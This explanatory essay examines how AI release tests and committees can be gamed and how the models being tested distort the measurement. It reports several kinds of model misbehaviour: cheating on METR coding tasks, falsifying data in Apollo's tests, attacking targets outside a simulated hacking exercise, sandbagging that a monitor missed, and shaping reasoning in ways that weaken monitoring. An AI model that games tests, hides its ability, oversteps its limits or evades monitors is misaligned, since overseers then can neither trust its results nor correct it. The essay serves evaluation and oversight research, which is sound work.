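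In the earlier vetting example, the tier had 7,920 honest users and 5 malicious ones. Suppose 1% of the honest users share or lose their accounts, each to one outsider, and one in ten of those outsiders wants to attack someone. That adds about eight malicious users, bringing the total to 13. Even perfect vetting would remove only the original five, so at that point the company should spend its money on protecting accounts.

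OpenAI has begun to do so. Individual members must sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. OpenAI has let organisations instead attest that their own sign-in systems resist phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into giving up a password. A key makes an account much harder to steal from a distance, but it doesn't stop a member from running requests on a friend's behalf. An attestation is reliable only if the organisation is honest and competent.

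#### Unauthorised access to Mythos

People can also bypass the vetting. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get access to Mythos Preview. A few members of a private online forum gained access the same day, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times. They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Fortune (2026) adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor.

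If the report is right, Anthropic's list of approved organisations was correct but didn't cover everyone using the model. A criterion such as "only approved partners have access" should therefore cover vendors and contractors as well as customers, and someone should test it by trying to gain access without approval. The case also weakens conclusions drawn from a limited release, because the company may not know which sessions belong to people it never approved.

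Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more reassuring. It describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. But the report covers only a selection of notable cases that Anthropic detected, and these models had been widely available for only a short time. The absence of other cases is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions worked.

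### Gaming a judgement

People can manipulate a release committee by influencing what it knows, who sits on it and how long it has to decide, even though it has no cutoff to stay below. There seems to be no public proof that an AI developer has done this on purpose, but it has happened in other industries.

The simplest method is selective briefing. Suppose testers write 300 pages about a model, and a product manager condenses them to ten. Every sentence in the summary can be true even if the summary omits the three failures that would have worried the committee most.

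The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows what can happen when warnings don't reach the people who decide. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it the same night. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the original advice.

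The choice of reviewers can matter as much as the choice of evidence. Suppose a company knows ten qualified experts, of whom six would approve a release and four would object. If it picks three at random, the chance that all three approve is one in six. If it knows their views and chooses the three itself, it can always get unanimous approval and truthfully announce that three independent experts agreed.

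Deadlines help whoever benefits from what happens by default. If a model is released unless reviewers object, the company can get it released by setting a short deadline. Reviewers given five days, rather than the 11 weeks METR spent on one threshold, will mostly be unable to show that anything is wrong.

A committee can also decide first and look for reasons afterwards. Its written justification may read exactly like an honest one, since the writer knows the conclusion and can leave out whatever doesn't support it. This is harder to detect than most gaming of a discrete trigger, because an auditor can't rerun the committee's discussion the way they could rerun a test.

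### Remedies and what they cost

#### Secret tests and public accountability

Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training models on them. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately. If a test has to be public, it suggests protecting the files with passwords and marking them with distinctive strings of text, so that developers can filter them out of their training data. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-bench Pro, the public test it switched to, so careful design seems to help even without full secrecy.

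A secret test is no longer secret once testers use it on a model running on the developer's own computers, because the developer receives every question. Singh and colleagues note that developers on Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts sent to their models this way. Testers therefore need new questions each time, or an arrangement that keeps the developer from recording them.

Keeping test questions secret also conflicts with public accountability, because outsiders can't check them. A biased test could block a good model or clear a bad one, and a company whose model was wrongly blocked would have trouble proving the bias.

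The testers can reduce this conflict while keeping most of the questions secret. They could publish what the test covers, how they score it and a few sample questions, and give the full set to two auditors from different organisations. Before the test, they could also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Auditors could later use it to confirm that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the result. Once a test is out of date, the testers could publish all of it except the questions about weapons, which stay dangerous. The public will therefore always depend partly on auditors for the most serious risks.

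#### Outside testers, more indicators and wider margins

Independent elicitation means that people who don't benefit from a release try to bring out the model's full ability. Skilled testers are scarcer than computing, which may not be the main cost. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 50 attempts at the simulated network attack with 100 million tokens each would cost $50,000. The testers also need access to a version without filters, which creates another copy that someone could steal. Paying them for each weakness they find would motivate them, but it would also create a cobra effect by rewarding them for reporting the same trick many times.

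*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics together and combining them with qualitative accounts. A company can train a model to pass one test more easily than several that work differently, and a tester's written impressions may reveal that a good score came from a trick. Using several tests helps less if the company writes them all itself.

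A safety margin makes it harder to pass by luck. Instead of requiring that the model answer fewer than 5% of restricted queries in a test, a policy could require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. To pass a 500-query test, a model could then answer at most 16 queries, or 3.2%. The model with a true rate of 6% would pass only 0.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten versions of it would pass would be about 3%, compared with 80% without the margin.

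Because of the margin, a model with an acceptable true rate of 4% would fail almost four times out of five. With 5,000 queries it would pass about 96% of the time, so the company can avoid most of these unfair failures by running a larger test.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. A company with a release criterion could register each test before running it and give an auditor all the results. But if every early result counted against the model, staff would have a reason to test less during development. A better rule would require the company to disclose all the runs but base the decision on a final test that it announces in advance.

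#### Random audits

Auditors don't have to repeat every test. Suppose they repeat one in five, chosen at random, and detect manipulation 80% of the time. A company that cheats on a release then has a 16% chance of getting caught. If it cheats on ten releases, the chance of getting caught at least once is about 83%.

Whether this deters a company depends on the penalty. If cheating lets it launch early and earn an extra $20 million, the penalty must be more than $125 million for the expected loss to exceed the gain. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, the same audits would deter only cheating worth less than $160,000. Customers' reactions to a scandal may matter more than the fine. Auditing every release would raise the chance of detection to 80% at five times the cost, but the penalty might still be too small.

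#### Written reasons and staff who can speak up

Before it sees any results, a committee can write down which findings would make it withhold a model, to guard against reasons invented afterwards. It can then record its decision, any dissent and the material it received, and an auditor can compare this record with the original list. If the committee had written that three successful attacks would stop the release, and it approved the model after five, it would have to explain why.

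Lawyers may later use written records against the company. People who know this write cautiously, or move the real discussion into unrecorded conversations. Candour would be less risky if the company deposited the documents with an auditor who opened them only after an incident or for a random check.

Many forms of gaming are visible only to employees. An engineer may know that her team gave a model 10 million tokens when the policy required 100 million, or that the summary for the committee left out three failures. She needs a way to report this to someone who doesn't depend on the launch, such as the board or an outside auditor. She also needs protection against losing her job or her shares in the company, because anonymity alone won't help much if only six people knew about the test.

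Some reports will be mistaken, and a few may come from people with a grudge or expose confidential material to too many readers. An auditor can check the engineer's claim about tokens against the logs in an afternoon, but a complaint that the committee "did not take the risk seriously" could take weeks to investigate and still end in disagreement. This is another reason to write at least part of every judgement-based trigger in terms that someone can check.

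## When the model being tested distorts the measurement

A release test is useful only if a model's behaviour during the test predicts its behaviour in use. That prediction can fail even when the company tests honestly. A model can score well by exploiting a fault in the test, act differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or score below its real ability.

Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, and the cars polluted far more on the road than in the tests. A language model can learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever gets a good grade.

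### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

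METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The wording of the task can also affect how often models cheat.

The result depends on how METR scores these attempts. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours:

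| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 40-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Even then, the interval reaches exactly 40 hours, so a stricter policy requiring the whole interval to be below the cutoff would still restrict Sol.

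A smaller example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have solved none of the five tasks or all of them, so its honest success rate is between 20% and 70%. The 40% figure is right only if the model would have done as well on those five as on the others, and is probably too high if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

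Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring useful work, since a customer doesn't want a program that only appears to run. For a trigger meant to detect danger, the same rule errs towards release, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task. A company should therefore choose the scoring rule before the test.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It also judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR therefore used its judgement in place of a measured figure, and part of its evidence came from the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this didn't change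 its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The 40-hour cutoff is invented, but people have proposed similar ones. A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, proposes halting development when the time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. Two months is about 350 hours of full-time work. An estimate of "over 270 hours" doesn't settle whether Sol had passed that cutoff. An independent body would also have faced the same choice of scoring rules as METR.

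### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that it is in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Measurements from 2026, which OpenAI published in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, include higher rates:

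| Setting | Model | Share of runs with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
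| The original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |

The figures, which range from 2% to 50.6%, come from settings too different to show a single trend, but Astra's rate was higher than the earlier model's in both direct comparisons. All the 2026 figures come from what the models wrote in their reasoning, so they miss any recognition a model didn't write down.

A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, and its written reasoning mentions a test in 500 of the 1,000. If all 10 cases are among the other 500 runs, the model misbehaves in 2% of the runs that most resemble real use, although the overall rate is 1%. Testers can correct for this only if the written reasoning correctly shows in which runs the model was aware of the test.

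In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that with so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a fully simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models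 wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. Because models can make this mistake, one that is careless whenever it suspects a test will sometimes be careless with real systems.

### Scoring below ability

The most ordinary reason for a misleadingly low score is that the model refuses to answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons and compared the result with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI uses the adjusted figure because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. The true figure is probably between the two, but a company that wants to rule out danger should use the higher one.

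Strategic underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to correct because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would take it below a cutoff of 75%. Sol's score fell just as far. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging, even when OpenAI had told Sol to avoid detection, but it missed most of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

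These experiments show that Astra can hide its ability when asked to, but not that it does so unasked. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found none. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in his newsletter *AI #194* that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that holds up, it is more worrying than the results of prompted experiments, but it wouldn't show that Astra had hidden an ability in a test that decided its release.

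### How well a monitor can follow a model

Testers could tolerate some of these distortions if they could reliably detect them. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions.

To measure it, OpenAI has the model perform a task and then asks the monitor a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. OpenAI compares the monitor's answers with the known facts and calculates a score from how much misbehaviour it catches and how much innocent behaviour it clears. If the score is the product of the two rates, a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent behaviour gets 0.72, while one that flags everything gets zero because it clears nothing.

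A model doesn't have to write down every step for a monitor to follow its reasoning. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The monitor can fill in that step itself.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and much of the gap closed when Astra reasoned for longer. Monitors given only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

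AISI's results point to two possible causes. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. If a model can control what its reasoning looks like, that reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

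OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that the model followed restrictions better than Sol, and that alignment is the main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. But OpenAI relies partly on reading the model's reasoning as evidence that it is well aligned. OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but did not specify the limit.

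### Monitorability as a condition for going further

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called monitorability fragile and asked developers to create standard measures of it, according to Crouse's *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (2025). OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits based partly on perplexity would go further by making monitorability a condition for progress. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each shared capability threshold, and that the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

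Making this a shared condition would stop companies from gaining an advantage over more careful rivals by choosing less readable designs. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its processing without writing it down. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Still, if release depended on monitorability, a company that chose a less readable design would risk a delay.

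But Goodhart's law also applies to the monitorability score once release depends on it. The simplest way for a developer to inflate the score is to test with long reasoning, which generally makes a model easier to monitor, and then sell a product that reasons briefly. A rule can prevent this by requiring tests at the settings customers use.

Training is a harder problem, because a developer could reward a model for reasoning that a monitor finds clear and get reasoning that reads well but no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers. The monitorability score would rise while the monitor became less useful. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the content of Sol's reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. A monitorability criterion would give companies a new reason to train on that content, so it should come with a ban on the practice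 and an auditor who can inspect the training records.

The model could also distort its monitorability score. OpenAI found that Astra could make itself less monitorable when instructed to, but apparently not more monitorable. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could mislead testers without raising its score, by behaving normally in the test and being harder to monitor afterwards.

METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably have noticed something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded incidents can therefore mean that the model has improved or that the monitoring is missing more. To tell which, a company needs a separate measure of how much its monitoring misses.

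### What testers can still use

#### Comparing tests with real use

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and had Astra and Sol each continue them in a simulated environment. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so test awareness that shows in the models' reasoning does not explain the difference.

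The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and the count includes only the misbehaviour that the monitor noticed. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, both models would have misbehaved equally often. A gap that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. A smaller gap would still make Astra look better than it is.

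Data from actual use avoids the simulation but comes only after some people have access.

#### Looking inside the model

Testers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally, which may reveal something its written reasoning omits. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI first monitors its models with activation probes, which look for telltale patterns in these numbers, and then has other AI models review the reasoning and actions.

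Developers usually build a probe from known examples of deception, so it may miss a kind that nobody has seen before. A pattern that indicates deception in those examples may mean something else in a new situation. If a company trains a model until the probe stops firing, the model may only have learned to produce a different pattern.

Outsiders need deep access to do this work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They include Goodfire, which will study model internals, and Apollo, which will examine whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, a large improvement on three days. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

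#### Wider margins

A safety margin protects against random error but is much less useful when the scoring rule itself is in doubt. METR's highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times its lowest, so a company with a 40-hour cutoff would have to lower it to about 1 hour 40 minutes to cover the difference. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the market, would have far exceeded that cutoff. The interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which no practical margin can cover.

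#### Restricting when the result is invalid

A policy can treat an invalid result as if the model had crossed the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The policy would have to define "invalid" beforehand. For example, a result could be invalid if reasonable ways of scoring cheating put the model on different sides of the cutoff. Under the 40-hour trigger, Sol would then need the stronger safeguards until a better test was available.

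The drawback is that some harmless models will face restrictions. METR doubted that Sol was unusually capable, so the presumption might well have restricted it needlessly. A rule that invalidated every test with substantial evaluation awareness would be even harsher, because Astra showed signs of it in about half of Apollo's runs at maximum effort. Companies would also be tempted to train models not to mention tests, which could lower the measured rate of awareness without changing how the models behave. Here too, mild restrictions such as closer monitoring are easier to defend.

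The restriction also needs a stated condition for ending it. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports searching for any solid framework that states what must be true before a company resumes after a pause. Apart from security levels for protecting weights, it found mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". A policy could name in advance a replacement for an invalid test, such as new tasks from outside testers who have already checked them for exploitable faults. If the replacement also proved invalid, the restriction would stay and the company would have to find other evidence.
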